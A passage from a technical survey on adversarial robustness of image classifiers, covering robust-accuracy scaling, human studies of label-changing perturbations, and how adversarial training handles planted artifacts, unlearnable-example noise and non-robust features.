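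The laws were useful in the range where the team could check them. They implied that the numbers of weights and images should grow at about the same rate, and that the previous record network was too large for its training computation. With the same training computation, a network with 79 million weights instead of 267 million reached 71.59%, about a point above that record. The team's largest run used 366 million weights and 500 million training samples, including repeats, and reached 73.71% under AutoAttack.

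The ceiling is a much longer extrapolation. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that reaching human performance would take about 10^30 arithmetic operations, or 3,000 years on 25,000 of the leading processors of 2024. Their best network took a little over 10^21. They fitted a second formula to more of the runs, and its constant is 0.52 instead of 0.48, which puts the ceiling nearer 87% by the same conversion. Nothing since has contradicted the forecast of slow progress. The best network in Bunzel's list from July 2026 is less than two points above 73.71%.

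### CIFAR-10 images that no longer fit their labels

To find out why robust accuracy might stop short of 100%, Bartoldson and colleagues examined the 2,629 test images that their best network got wrong under AutoAttack. Three members of the research team and GPT-4 chose one of the ten classes for each attacked image and rated their confidence as low or high. The three people later did the same for the original images. Their average accuracy was 25% lower on the attacked versions, and each person's was at least 21% lower.

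The team counted an attacked image as valid if at least two of the four raters gave the dataset's label, or if one person gave it with high confidence. By this rule, 727 of the 2,629 images were invalid. They sorted these into two groups:

- In 39% of the invalid images, or about 284, the network and most of the people made the same mistake. Bartoldson and colleagues call these images deceptive. In one, the attack had turned a horse into something that people took for another animal.
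- The remaining images were ambiguous, with no object that the raters could clearly recognize.

Only the deceptive images, about 3% of the 10,000 test images, show that a perturbation of at most 8/255 can change the true label to another class. In the ambiguous images, the original label no longer fits well, but no other class has replaced it. Both kinds are a problem for training, and the team found signs that weaker attacks can also produce them. After the ten-step PGD attack used in training, the horse looked like something between a horse and a dog.

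Assuming people would correctly label all 7,371 images on which the attack failed, their average accuracy over the attacked test set would be 90.46%. Excluding the 727 invalid images raises this estimate to 96.46% and the network's accuracy from 73.71% to 79.49%.

The human estimate is close to the 90% ceiling from the scaling laws, and Bartoldson and colleagues take this as a sign that invalid images cause the ceiling. The match may be partly coincidence, because the human estimate depends on which images one network got wrong and the ceiling depends on the choice of formula.

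The count of 727 could also be too high or too low. The three human raters belonged to the team and had no special training for the task. CIFAR-10 pictures are tiny, and some are hard to recognize even without an attack. The network misclassifies about 630 test images without a perturbation, and these are among the 2,629. The count could also miss cases, because the team did not examine the 7,371 images that the network got "right". If the ball around one of them contains a picture of another class and the network still assigns it the original label, the benchmark counts this as a success, as it did for the certified MNIST network.

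All the images were made by attacking one very robust network, which probably made the share of invalid images much higher than it would be for an ordinary network. Attacks on ordinary networks find perturbations that mean little to people.

### Perturbations that change what people see

In *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023) used PGD to perturb ImageNet photographs of animals, guided either by an ordinary ResNet-50 or by a robust one trained on L2 perturbations. Then 119 people saw the pictures for 200 milliseconds each and chose one of nine categories, such as dog, bird or crab.

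At an L2 budget of 30, perturbations from an ordinary network had little effect on people's answers. With perturbations from a network trained at a radius of 3, about 90% of answers differed from the original category. When these perturbations were aimed at a particular category, people chose it about 60% of the time, against 11% by chance. Blending in a real picture of the target category at the same budget had no effect. The result also held for photographs from outside the dataset, with 55% success on pictures collected from the internet and social media.

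The short viewing time does not seem to explain this, because results were similar from 100 to 800 milliseconds. People still needed about twice the perturbation that the networks did for the same disruption. They also had to pick one of the nine categories, so some of the 90% may be guesses about pictures that no longer showed anything clearly.

An L2 budget of 30 is small compared with the typical distance of 130 between two ImageNet photographs, but large by the standards of adversarial training. Spread evenly over an image's 150,528 values, it changes each by about 20/255. The usual L∞ radius of 4/255 allows an L2 norm of at most 6.1. The experiment shows that the label-change distance of many photographs is no more than 30, which is about five times that maximum. Smaller L∞ perturbations have been enough for single images. Tramèr and colleagues cite one of 16/255 that made a cat look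 like a print on a shower curtain, which is also an ImageNet class.

There is one informal report of label changes at a customary radius on a third dataset, CIFAR-100. In *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles*, Fort (2025) attacked a defense that combines predictions made from an image at several resolutions. He showed a lecture audience two of the successfully attacked images, both perturbed within 8/255, and gave them a short list of classes to choose from. Most of the audience mistook a house for a road and the sea for a mountain, as the classifier had. Fort chose only these two images to show, so we can't tell from them how common such label changes are.

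Fort's note also describes how a false case can arise. Another team's attack on the same defense ran for up to 20 rounds and applied the 8/255 limit to the change from the previous round's output, so the total change could reach 160/255, which anyone would notice. Claims about label changes therefore require checking the total distance from the original image.

The same technique can make the original class clearer. *L-WISE (2024)* used small perturbations from a robust network to strengthen the correct category for people learning to recognize it. The paper also discusses whether such changes bring out features already in the picture or add new ones.

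### Whether a network can measure the distance

*Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (Reznik, Sipper and colleagues, November 2026) gives reason to doubt that robust networks can replace human raters in estimating ε*, even though these networks can find perturbations that work on people. Reznik and colleagues took four ImageNet networks trained at the usual radius and used an image generator to produce 1,008 pictures on which two of the networks confidently disagreed. Sixty people chose between the two classes, with ten answers for each picture.

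Each network agreed with people on 49% to 51% of the pictures made to target it. The average over the four had to be 50%, because whenever two networks give different answers, a person's choice can match only one of them. But none of the four agreed with people noticeably more than the others. Confusing pictures cannot explain the low figure, since the majority answer of the other participants predicted a person's choice at least 85% of the time.

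A fairer comparison uses 17 other robust networks that were not used to make the pictures. They agreed with individual participants 67.3% of the time, while participants agreed with one another 81.3% of the time. Networks with higher robust accuracy did not agree with people significantly more. The study shows that training inside small balls leaves class boundaries where people would not put them. It does not measure ε* or contradict the robustness figures, because the pictures were not small perturbations of photographs.

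People also disagree about where the true label changes. In *Synthesizing Images on Perceptual Boundaries of ANNs*, Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2025) generated handwritten digits near the decision boundaries of neural networks and collected 116,715 answers from 246 participants. Participants gave different answers for more than half of the 19,943 images. Some of this disagreement reflected consistent differences between people, since a network tuned to one participant's earlier answers predicted that person's choices about 5 points better than one tuned to the whole group. Near a boundary, ε* is therefore more a range than a single value, and researchers have to choose a threshold, as Tramèr and colleagues did with their 70%.

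### Classes that lie far apart

In *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) computed the L∞ distance from each training image to the nearest training image with a different label. They did this for MNIST, CIFAR-10, SVHN (photographed house numbers) and Restricted ImageNet, which groups some of ImageNet's classes into a few broad ones.

| Dataset | Smallest distance between classes | Half of that distance | Radius in their experiments |
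|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.737 | 0.369 | 0.1 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.212 | 0.106 | 0.031 |
| SVHN | 0.094 | 0.047 | 0.031 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.180 | 0.090 | 0.005 |

The last two rows leave out a few very noisy images and duplicates with conflicting labels. In every row, half the distance is larger than the radius, so the balls around images of different classes do not overlap.

Yang and colleagues proved that if images of different classes are always at least 2r apart, a classifier can be both accurate and robust to perturbations smaller than r. The classifier gives each image the label of the nearest class. An image from the dataset is at distance 0 from its own class and at least 2r from any other. A perturbation smaller than r changes each distance by less than r, so the image's own class is still the nearest. Yang and colleagues conclude that robust networks lose clean accuracy because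 of current training methods, not because of the task.

This result and the human studies are compatible because they concern different images. Yang and colleagues measured distances between pictures in the dataset, while Tramèr and colleagues and Bartoldson and colleagues constructed new pictures. Changing an image into the nearest dataset picture of another class changes its true label, so the distance between the two is an upper bound on ε*. A much smaller perturbation can also change the true label, so ε* can be well below that distance.

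On MNIST, balls of radius 0.3 around digits from different classes do not overlap, so by Yang and colleagues' theorem, some classifier gives the dataset's label everywhere inside them. But for about a quarter of the digits that Tramèr and colleagues altered by hand, people read a different digit somewhere in the ball, and the classifier is wrong there. On CIFAR-10, Sharif and colleagues reduced people's accuracy to 36% at a radius of 0.1, which is also just below half the distance between classes.

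Yang and colleagues warn that their distances describe samples, not every image that could occur, and that curated datasets contain few dogs that look like cats. Their conclusion about training is still well supported. A CIFAR-10 network they trained with PGD resisted a ten-step attack on about 93% of the training images but only 44% of the test images, so its main difficulty was with new images. In Bartoldson and colleagues' count, 1,902 of the 2,629 attacked images that their network got wrong still fitted their labels, which also supports the conclusion.

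## Artifacts small enough for the ball to remove

Adversarial training can stop a classifier from using an artifact only if the attack can alter that artifact within the ball. When someone has added the artifact to an image, we can check this by comparing the norm of the addition with the ball's radius. The perturbation that erases the artifact is the addition with the opposite sign, so it has the same norm.

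### Which cues a ball can reach

The table gives the size of the perturbation that erases each of three cues from a CIFAR-10 picture, and the customary balls that contain it:

| Cue | L∞ | L2 | L1 | Pixels changed | Customary balls that can erase it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faint pattern of 8/255 on every value | 0.031 | 1.74 | 96.4 | 1,024 | L∞ |
| White patch of 3 × 3 pixels on black | 1 | 5.2 | 27 | 9 | None |
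| One white pixel on black | 1 | 1.73 | 3 | 1 | L1 |

An L∞ perturbation of up to 8/255 can erase the faint pattern completely, even though the pattern covers the whole image. An L2 perturbation of up to 0.5 can weaken it by only 29%, and an L1 perturbation of up to 12 by about 12%.

None of the three balls contains a perturbation that erases the white patch. In the L∞ ball, an attack can darken the patch and brighten its surroundings by 8/255 each, which leaves 94% of the contrast. In the L1 ball, it can turn only four of the nine pixels black. An L0 ball that allows nine changed pixels does contain a perturbation that erases the patch.

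The faint pattern and the single pixel have almost the same L2 norm, so any L2 ball large enough to remove one can remove almost all of the other. An L∞ ball can be sized to remove only the pattern, while an L1 ball can be sized to remove only the pixel.

### Weakening, erasing and reversing a cue

Suppose that pictures of horses carry a pattern that raises or lowers each value by a, and that pictures of cars carry the same pattern with all its signs reversed. What an L∞ attack can do to the pattern depends on its radius ε:

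- If ε is less than a, the attack can weaken the pattern to an amplitude of a − ε.
- If ε is a, it can erase the pattern.
- If ε is 2a, it can reverse the pattern, so that a horse carries the complete cue for a car.

For training, the attack only needs to be able to erase the pattern, because once it can do so in both horses and cars, the pattern no longer separates the perturbed images. If the attack can only weaken the pattern, the pattern still separates the images perfectly, but with a smaller margin, and whether the network keeps relying on it depends on what other features it can use. Reversing the pattern matters more when testing a classifier, because one that relies on the pattern will then label the horse a car.

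If a cue is present in one class and absent from the others, an attack can make it uninformative with half the radius needed to erase it. The attack removes half of the cue from images in the first class and adds half to images in the others, so the cue no longer distinguishes them. For the white patch on black, this happens at an L∞ radius of 0.5 or an L2 radius of 2.6.

### A lower and an upper limit on the radius

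If r is the smallest radius at which the attack makes the artifact useless, the training radius should satisfy

r ≤ ε < ε*(x),

where ε*(x) is the label-change distance of the image and both distances use the same norm. The image should also stay recognizable throughout the ball. A single radius for a whole dataset has to be large enough for the strongest copy of the artifact and small enough for the most easily changed image.

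For the faint pattern on CIFAR-10, an L∞ radius of 8/255 meets both limits on most images. No L∞ radius works for the white patch, because a radius of 0.5 also lets the attack turn the whole picture gray. An L0 budget of nine pixels is enough to erase the patch and leaves most of a horse intact. The same artifact can therefore be removable in one norm but not in another.

### A guarantee for shifted training images

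Adversarial training comes with a guarantee when the ball is large enough to remove the artifact. In *Better Safe Than Sorry*, Tao, Feng and colleagues (2021) considered an adversary who shifts each training image by at most ε, leaving the labels correct, to make networks trained on the shifted images fail on ordinary ones. The adversarial risk is the average, over images, of the highest loss within the ball of radius ε around each image. They proved that this risk on the shifted images is at least as large as the ordinary risk on the originals. Lowering it therefore lowers an upper bound on the ordinary risk.

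The proof is short. Let x be an original image with label y, and let x′ = x + p be its shifted version, with ‖p‖ ≤ ε. The perturbation −p has the same norm as p, so the ball of radius ε around x′ contains x. The loss at x cannot exceed the highest loss in that ball:

L(f(x), y) ≤ max_δ L(f(x′ + δ), y), with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε.

Averaging both sides over all images gives the theorem. Tao and colleagues state it for distributions of images. In their version, the distance between two distributions is at most ε if we can pair the images of one with images of the other that have the same label, so that no pair is more than ε apart.

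The theorem holds in any norm, as long as the shift and the training ball use the same one. It holds even if some perturbations in the ball change the true label, because it concerns only the original images. But the upper bound is useful only if training makes the adversarial risk low. PGD may miss the worst perturbation, and a low risk on the training images may not carry over to new ones. If the training radius is smaller than the shift, the guarantee does not apply.

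### Random patterns in the training set

Tao and colleagues tested the method on CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18 and an L∞ radius of 8/255 for both the shift and the training. In the simplest case, they drew one random pattern for each class, with every value between −8/255 and 8/255, and added it to all the training pictures of that class. The test pictures had no patterns. They also tried perturbations computed with an ordinarily trained network. Accuracy on the ordinary test pictures was:

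| Change to the training images | Ordinary training | Training with random noise | PGD training |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.62% | 94.26% | 85.18% |
| Random pattern for each class | 10.12% | 27.56% | 84.57% |
| Perturbation of each image towards a wrong class | 15.70% | 17.32% | 84.18% |
| Perturbation of each image towards its own class | 61.35% | 63.36% | 86.74% |
| One perturbation per class, towards a wrong class | 9.40% | 10.52% | 86.37% |

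Guessing among ten classes would give 10% accuracy. The ordinarily trained network learned the random patterns and almost nothing about the objects, although the objects were still clearly visible in the pictures. PGD training brought accuracy back to within 0.6 percentage points of what it reached on unmodified pictures. Random noise of the same size helped much less, presumably because it rarely cancels a particular pattern.

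PGD training also lowers accuracy on unmodified pictures by about 9 points (last column), so it helps only if the artifact would lower accuracy by more than that. Each figure comes from a single run, so differences of a point or two between the rows mean little.

Adversarial training can work even when the ball is too small to erase the artifact. In a second experiment, Tao and colleagues tested different training radii against perturbations with an L2 norm of up to 0.5. The best radius was about 0.4 for perturbations shared by a whole class and 0.25 for perturbations computed for each image. A radius of about 0.1 undid much of the damage from random patterns, although a ball of that size can weaken a pattern of norm 0.5 by only a fifth. Random patterns may be fragile, since a DenseNet-121 did not rely on them even in ordinary training.

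### Unlearnable examples

Huang, Ma and colleagues (2021), in *Unlearnable Examples*, planted artifacts to let people publish photographs that others could not use to train a classifier. Their method trains a network for a few steps, then uses PGD to change each image so that the loss falls, rather than rises as in the usual attack. It repeats both steps until the network makes few errors. The resulting "error-minimizing" noise makes the label so easy to predict that a network trained on these images learns little from the rest of the picture.

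A ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 images with added noise of at most 8/255 reached only 19.9% accuracy on ordinary test images when each training image had its own noise, and 16.4% when each class shared one pattern. The effect depends on nearly every training image carrying the noise. When 80% of the images had their own noise and 20% were clean, accuracy was 86.9%, slightly above the 84.3% from training on the clean images alone. To classify the clean images, the network has to learn something other than the noise. An artifact present in only some images can still mislead a classifier, however. The source tag that misled the Fisher vector classifier appeared in only about a fifth of the horse images in PASCAL VOC.

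Adversarial training largely defeats error-minimizing noise. Fu, He and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Unlearnable Examples*, measured how large the training radius has to be, and designed a version of the noise to survive such training. To compute it, they put an attack inside the procedure and chose the noise that keeps the loss low even after the attack has perturbed the image. Both kinds of noise in the table have a radius of 8/255, and the robust kind anticipates attacks of up to 4/255. The figures are a ResNet-18's accuracy on ordinary CIFAR-10 test pictures:

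| Training radius | Clean training images | Error-minimizing noise | Robust noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 94.7% | 13.2% | 27.1% |
| 1/255 | 93.7% | 22.1% | 28.2% |
| 2/255 | 92.4% | 71.4% | 30.7% |
| 3/255 | 90.9% | 87.7% | 35.8% |
| 4/255 | 89.5% | 88.6% | 48.2% |

A training radius of 3/255 overcame most of the damage from the original noise, although it could not erase noise of 8/255. Against the robust noise, a training radius of 4/255 left accuracy 41 points below its level on clean images. This is consistent with Tao and colleagues' theorem, because the training radius was only half the noise radius. Fu and colleagues reached the same limit by showing that if the training radius is at least as large as the noise radius, an attack can always undo the noise, so the noise cannot push the loss below its value on the clean image.

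The robust noise was sensitive to other details of training. Without a step that averages over random crops and flips, it gave no protection at a training radius of 2/255 or more. Even with that step, it barely affected a DenseNet-121, which reached 81.5% accuracy at a radius of 4/255, against 83.3% on clean images.

### A cue of one pixel

Wu, Chen and colleagues (2022) tested the ball's reach more directly in *One-Pixel Shortcut*. For each class, they searched every pixel position and eight extreme colors for the combination that would differ most, and most consistently, from the original pictures. They then set that pixel to that color in every training picture of the class. The change has an L2 norm of at most 1.73, about the same as changing every value by 8/255, but it is far outside an L∞ ball of radius 8/255.

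A ResNet-18 was trained on CIFAR-10 pictures containing either the single pixel or error-minimizing noise, then tested on ordinary pictures. Adversarial training used L∞ perturbations of up to 8/255. Cutout hides a random square of each training picture, and RandAugment applies random changes such as rotations and color shifts.

| Training method | Clean images | Error-minimizing noise | One pixel |
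|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.0% | 19.6% | 15.6% |
| Cutout | 94.8% | 25.8% | 61.7% |
| RandAugment | 94.9% | 51.7% | 71.2% |
| Adversarial | 82.7% | 83.0% | 11.1% |
| Adversarial with Cutout | 84.6% | 84.2% | 24.6% |
| Adversarial with RandAugment | 85.5% | 85.1% | 44.9% |

Adversarial training completely removed the effect of the faint noise but did nothing against the altered pixel. Cutout worked against the pixel but not the noise, because it often hides a single pixel but leaves most of a pattern that covers the whole picture. An L1 ball of radius 12 contains the change to the pixel, so L1 training should work better against it, provided the attack used in training finds that change.

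With the pixel in the training set, Cutout alone reached 61.7%, but Cutout with adversarial training reached only 24.6%. On clean images, adding adversarial training to Cutout lowered accuracy by only about 10 points. The drop was probably larger with the pixel because the L∞ attack destroys many faint cues that would have helped the network recognize the object but cannot remove the pixel, which makes the pixel relatively more useful. If so, adversarial training can increase a network's reliance on an artifact outside the ball.

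### Newer noise

By the theorem, noise should do little harm when the training radius is at least as large as the noise radius and the adversarial risk is low. *EntF*, a method described in *A Survey on Unlearnable Data* (2025), is meant to keep that risk high. It moves each training image away from the center of its own class in a network's internal features, or towards the center of the nearest other class, so that the classes share features. The training attack can then move the image further in the same direction. If the classes overlap as a result, no network can have a low adversarial risk, and the theorem guarantees little.

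In *Why Do Unlearnable Examples Work*, however, Zhu, Miao and colleagues (2026) classify EntF noise as ineffective against ordinary training, so someone who publishes photographs would have to guess how others will train on them.

*Towards Provably Unlearnable Examples via Bayes Error Optimisation* (2025) reports noise that limited accuracy to 74.5% under PGD training, 21.5 points below ordinary training on the original images. Part of that gap comes from adversarial training itself, which usually lowers accuracy and did so by about 9 points in Tao and colleagues' experiment.

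Zhu and colleagues also questioned the common explanation that networks fail on such noise because it offers a simple linear cue. If this fully explained the failure, linear classifiers should do at least as badly as deep networks. But on CIFAR-10, linear classifiers trained on the noisy images had over 30% accuracy, while deep networks fell to as little as 10%. One type of noise is even harder to separate with a linear classifier than the clean images are.

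They proposed instead that the noise works by reducing the mutual information between a network's features for clean and noisy images, which measures how much one set of features reveals about the other. Across ten kinds of noise, including plain random noise, a larger reduction generally went with a larger loss of accuracy (rank correlation 0.78). They then designed noise that pulls the features of each class close together, which lowers an upper bound on the mutual information. This noise reduced a ResNet-18's accuracy to 9.95%. The correlation is suggestive but not conclusive, because learning the wrong cues could also make a network's features less informative.

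### Useful signal that the ball removes

The attack changes whatever lowers the correct class's score, whether or not it is an artifact. *Can Adversarial Training Be Manipulated By Non-Robust Features?* (Tao, Feng and colleagues, 2022) restates a model by Tsipras and colleagues that shows the harm this can do. Each "image" has a label y, which is +1 or −1, and d + 1 values with independent normal noise of standard deviation σ. One value has mean y and is a strong cue. The other d values have mean ηy, where η is much smaller than 1, so each is a weak cue.

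The most accurate classifier on clean images gives the strong value a weight of 1 and each weak value a weight of η. An L∞ attack with ε = 2η can reverse every weak cue, from ηy to −ηy, but only slightly reduces the strong one. A classifier that uses only the strong value is therefore much more robust. With η = 0.05, d = 1,200 and σ = 1, the accuracies are:

| Values used | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack, ε = 0.1 |
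|---|---|---|
| All | 97.7% | 14.7% |
| Only the strong one | 84.1% | 81.6% |

Since ε exceeds η, adversarial training sets the weights of the weak values to zero, and the classifier loses 13.6 points of clean accuracy. In this model, training would discard the weak values because they are small, whether they came from an artifact such as a faint watermark or a real feature such as the fine texture of an animal's fur.

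*A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features* (Garg, Sharan and colleagues, 2018) makes a similar point by constructing robust features without labels. The method links all images within a chosen distance of each other, then assigns each image a number so that the numbers vary across the dataset but differ little between linked images. Suppose the images form two clusters, with distances of at most 4ε inside a cluster and at least 10ε between clusters. A feature that records which cluster an image belongs to cannot change under any perturbation of size ε. It might separate horses from cars, or pictures with and without a conspicuous tag. Robustness depends on distances between images, and we cannot tell from those distances which property determines the true label.

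### Training images that reinforce weak cues

Tao and colleagues also showed in 2022 that their earlier theorem covers clean accuracy but not robust accuracy. Suppose an adversary strengthens every cue in the training images by ε, so that the weak cues have a mean of (η + ε)y. Adversarial training with radius ε can reduce that mean only to ηy, so the weak cues still help, and the trained classifier gives the cues the same relative weights as the most accurate classifier on clean images. In ordinary test images, the weak cues have a mean of only ηy, and an attack reverses them.

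The classifier ignores the weak cues in this model only if the training radius is at least ε + η. For any data, a radius of 2ε is enough to keep the guarantee, because the original image is within ε of its altered version and a test-time perturbation moves the original by at most ε. A ball of radius 2ε around the altered version therefore contains every such perturbed image.

The effect was large on CIFAR-10. Tao and colleagues perturbed each training image by up to 8/255 towards its own class, using a slightly robust network to compute the perturbations, and then trained a ResNet-18 with PGD:

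| Training images | Training radius | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 8/255 | 82.2% | 47.0% |
| Perturbed | 8/255 | 88.1% | 35.4% |
| Perturbed | 14/255 | 80.0% | 48.6% |

The larger radius restored the robust accuracy. It also brings the training closer to the label-change distance, so this remedy has a limited range.

### Networks trained on images with the wrong labels

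Tsipras and colleagues designed the weak cues in their model to be useful. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, asked whether real images contain such cues. They defined a feature as any function that turns an image into a number. A feature is useful if it correlates with the label, and robust if it still does so after the worst perturbation in the ball. A non-robust feature is useful on ordinary images, but a perturbation in the ball can destroy or reverse its correlation with the label.

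To test whether non-robust features are enough to recognize objects, they built a training set as follows:

1. Take an image from the ordinary training set, say a dog.
2. Choose a target class, say cat.
3. Perturb the image slightly until an ordinarily trained network classifies it as a cat.
4. Store the perturbed image with the label "cat".

To a person, the resulting pictures look mislabeled. Ilyas and colleagues chose the target class at random in one version of the set. In the other, they derived it from the original class by a fixed rule, so that, for example, every dog was labeled "cat". They trained new networks on each version in the usual way and tested them on ordinary, correctly labeled pictures.

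| Training set | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Random target class | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Target class by a fixed rule | 43.7% | 64.4% |

The fixed rule is the harder test because a network that learned the visible shapes in that training set would label every dog a cat and get almost every test picture wrong. An accuracy of 43.7% means that the network often relied on the perturbations instead, and that what it learned from them also applies to unperturbed pictures of cats.

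Ilyas and colleagues also tried to remove non-robust features from the data. For each training image, they started from an unrelated picture and changed it until an adversarially trained network's last internal layer gave nearly the same values for both. The new picture should then contain the features the robust network uses, while its other features should have no link to the label. Ordinary training on these pictures produced a network with substantial robust accuracy. When they made the pictures with an ordinary network instead, the network trained on them was accurate on clean images but had almost no robustness. Vulnerability to attack therefore depends on which features the training data contain, as well as on how the network is trained.

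### Are non-robust features artifacts?

Ilyas and colleagues argued that non-robust features are real patterns in the data. They wrote that, to a classifier trained only for accuracy, a tail or ears are no more natural than any other equally predictive feature. Several researchers replied in the journal *Distill*, and Ilyas and colleagues discuss three of the replies in their paper.

Gabriel Goh pointed out that the perturbations might carry some robust features of the target class into the relabeled images. He found that a network could gain a little test accuracy from this leakage when the target classes were random. Choosing the target classes by a fixed rule largely avoids this problem, because the robust features then point to the wrong class.

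In another reply, Goh showed that the definition of a non-robust feature is too broad. The sum of a robust feature, such as the shape of a dog, and a meaningless quantity that an attack can easily change correlates with the label. A perturbation can reverse that correlation, so the sum counts as useful and non-robust, although the part that the attack changes carries no information. Ilyas and colleagues accepted this criticism of the definition, but answered that such combinations cannot explain their experiment, since a network that had learned only the meaningless part would do no better than chance on ordinary pictures.

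Preetum Nakkiran constructed adversarial examples that do not use non-robust features. Networks trained on these examples, labeled with the target classes, did not learn to classify ordinary pictures, and the perturbations did not transfer to other networks. So some adversarial examples are errors specific to one network. Ilyas and colleagues agreed that their results do not rule this out. They claim only that useful non-robust features exist and are enough to make a network vulnerable.

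Later experiments support that claim. *Adversarial Examples Make Strong Poisons* (2021) trained networks on adversarially perturbed images that kept their original labels. The networks fitted these images almost perfectly, but did as badly on the unperturbed versions of the same images as on new images. According to the paper, this happens because a dog image perturbed towards "cat" teaches the network to associate cat features with the label "dog".

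This result seems to conflict with Huang and colleagues' earlier finding that adversarial noise computed separately for each image did not prevent learning. The choice of target may explain the difference. Huang and colleagues' noise raised the loss without aiming at a particular class, while Tao and colleagues' successful version perturbed all images of a class towards the same wrong class, which gives the network a consistent cue.

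Tao and colleagues (2022) used perturbations that made an adversarially trained network rely more on non-robust features, and its accuracy on ordinary test images rose by 6 points. Those features must therefore carry information that adversarial training normally discards.

These results do not settle whether non-robust features are artifacts, because a property can predict the labels of new test pictures without being a core feature. The source tag also predicted horses in test pictures, because these came from the same collection as the training pictures. CIFAR-10's training and test pictures also share a source, so the relabeling experiment cannot distinguish a faint regularity in how dogs look from one in how people collected and shrank the photographs. However, a perturbation can change a non-robust feature without changing what people see. Such a feature does not determine the true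 label, so most non-robust features count as artifacts. They are still useful, and a classifier that loses them becomes less accurate whenever its test images come from the same source as its training images.

### Feature purification

Ilyas and colleagues describe adversarial training as preventing a network from using certain features. Allen-Zhu and Li (2020), in *Feature Purification*, argue that it mostly cleans the features the network has already learned. In their model, each image is a combination of a few elements from a large dictionary, plus noise, and the label depends on which elements are present and on their signs.

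Ordinary training gives each neuron a large weight on an element it detects and small weights on many others. Allen-Zhu and Li call these small weights a "dense mixture". An ordinary image contains only a few elements, so the mixture hardly responds to it and does not reduce accuracy on clean images. A perturbation can contain a little of every element, and then the small responses add up. Adversarial training removes the mixture and leaves the large weight in place.

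Allen-Zhu and Li proved that ordinary training gives a two-layer network nearly perfect clean accuracy but almost no robust accuracy, however many training images it uses. Adversarial training with a simple one-step attack then makes the network robust to every perturbation within the attack's radius. They also proved that no linear classifier can achieve meaningful robust accuracy on this task, even when one can separate the clean images. This fits Mądry and colleagues' observation that small networks fail at adversarial training.

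Allen-Zhu and Li found similar changes in deeper networks on CIFAR-10. They trained a ResNet-34 in the ordinary way, then trained it further on adversarial examples. Its clean accuracy was above 80% before the adversarial training and above 65% after it, while its robust accuracy rose from 0% to 42%. The weights of most neurons pointed in nearly the same direction before and after adversarial training, but had little in common with their random starting values. Ordinary training had therefore already found most of what the robust network used.

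This account is plausible for a network that has learned the right features imperfectly, but less so when a planted cue has displaced them. Tao and colleagues' ordinarily trained network had learned the random patterns and almost nothing about the objects, so cleaning its features could not have produced 84.57% accuracy. Their PGD-trained network was trained separately, on perturbed images from the beginning, so it could learn the objects before it came to depend on the patterns. Allen-Zhu and Li's theorem does not cover whether adversarial training works as well on a network that already relies on an artifact.

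## Artifacts too large for the ball, such as backgrounds

Wu and colleagues' results with an altered pixel suggested that adversarial training can increase a network's reliance on an artifact that the attack cannot remove. That pixel was planted deliberately, but backgrounds are an artifact of almost every collection of photographs, since most ships are on water and most cows are on grass. Two ImageNet photographs are typically about 130 apart in L2 distance, so replacing half of a picture takes a perturbation of about 130/√2, or 92, if both halves differ equally. The L2 radii used to train ImageNet networks are rarely above 5. An attack only has to change the features that the network takes from the background, but even this may require a larger perturbation than changing the object.

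### How a shared budget favors artifacts

Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi (2022), in *Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness*, showed with a linear model why training can favor such artifacts. The model predicts a number y from a list of features x, some of them core features and the rest artifacts. In truth, y depends only on the core features:

y = θ°·x + w,

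where θ° is zero for every artifact and w is random noise with standard deviation σ. The features follow a normal distribution with covariance matrix Σ. The artifacts correlate with the core features, so they carry some information about y.

Suppose the model uses weights θ and makes an error r = y − θ·x. An attack of radius ε can increase the size of this error by at most ε‖θ‖\*, where ‖θ‖\* is the dual norm of the weights. The adversarial loss is therefore the average of (|r| + ε‖θ‖\*)². The error has a normal distribution with variance

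s² = (θ − θ°)ᵀΣ(θ − θ°) + σ²,

and its average size is √(2/π)·s, or about 0.8s. Expanding the square gives

loss = s² + 2√(2/π)·ε·s·‖θ‖\* + ε²‖θ‖\*².

The first term is the ordinary loss, which is lowest when θ = θ° and the artifacts have no weight. The other two terms grow with the dual norm, so training can lower the total loss by shrinking the dual norm, even if the ordinary loss rises.

A small example shows when using an artifact is worthwhile. Let there be one core feature with standard deviation 1, and let y equal this feature plus noise with standard deviation 0.1. The artifact is a copy of the core feature with its own noise, of standard deviation 0.3. At a radius of 0.5, the formula gives these losses:

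| Attack | Core feature only, weights (1, 0) | Both features, weights (0.5, 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.010 | 0.033 |
| L1 | 0.340 | 0.167 |
| L2 | 0.340 | 0.259 |
| L∞ | 0.340 | 0.426 |
| L∞, artifact three times as large | 0.340 | 0.240 |

Without an attack, the artifact only adds noise. Under L1 and L2, an attack that changes one feature more must change the other less, and splitting the weights lowers the dual norm from 1 to 0.5 under L1 and 0.71 under L2. An L∞ attack can change both features by the full ε, so splitting the weights doesn't help. In the last row, the artifact's values are three times as large, so a weight of 0.167 is enough for the same contribution to the prediction. Changing the artifact by ε then has only a third of the effect, so using the artifact helps the model even under L∞.

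Moayeri and colleagues found the same pattern with two core features and three artifacts. Under L1 and L2, the artifacts' share of the squared weights rose with the radius. Under L∞, the model relied on the artifacts only when their scale was larger than that of the core features. With L1 training, the artifacts' share of the squared weights levels off at their share of the features, for example 60% if six of ten features are artifacts. This happens because the dual norm for L1 depends only on the largest weight, so raising the smaller weights to the same size does not increase it.

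The L∞ condition also fits Tramèr and colleagues' artificial task, where the artifact was twice as large as the core feature and training at a large radius favored the artifact.

A model that relies on artifacts performs worse when their correlation with the core features changes. Moayeri and colleagues adversarially trained one model on all the features and another on the core features alone, then randomly altered the correlations in the test data. The model trained on all the features was consistently more vulnerable to this change, even where it had the lower loss on unaltered data.

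The analysis treats every feature as either wholly core or wholly an artifact. In photographs the two can overlap, since an object's color may be partly characteristic and partly accidental. The formula also describes the training objective, not what a deep network learns from a limited number of images.

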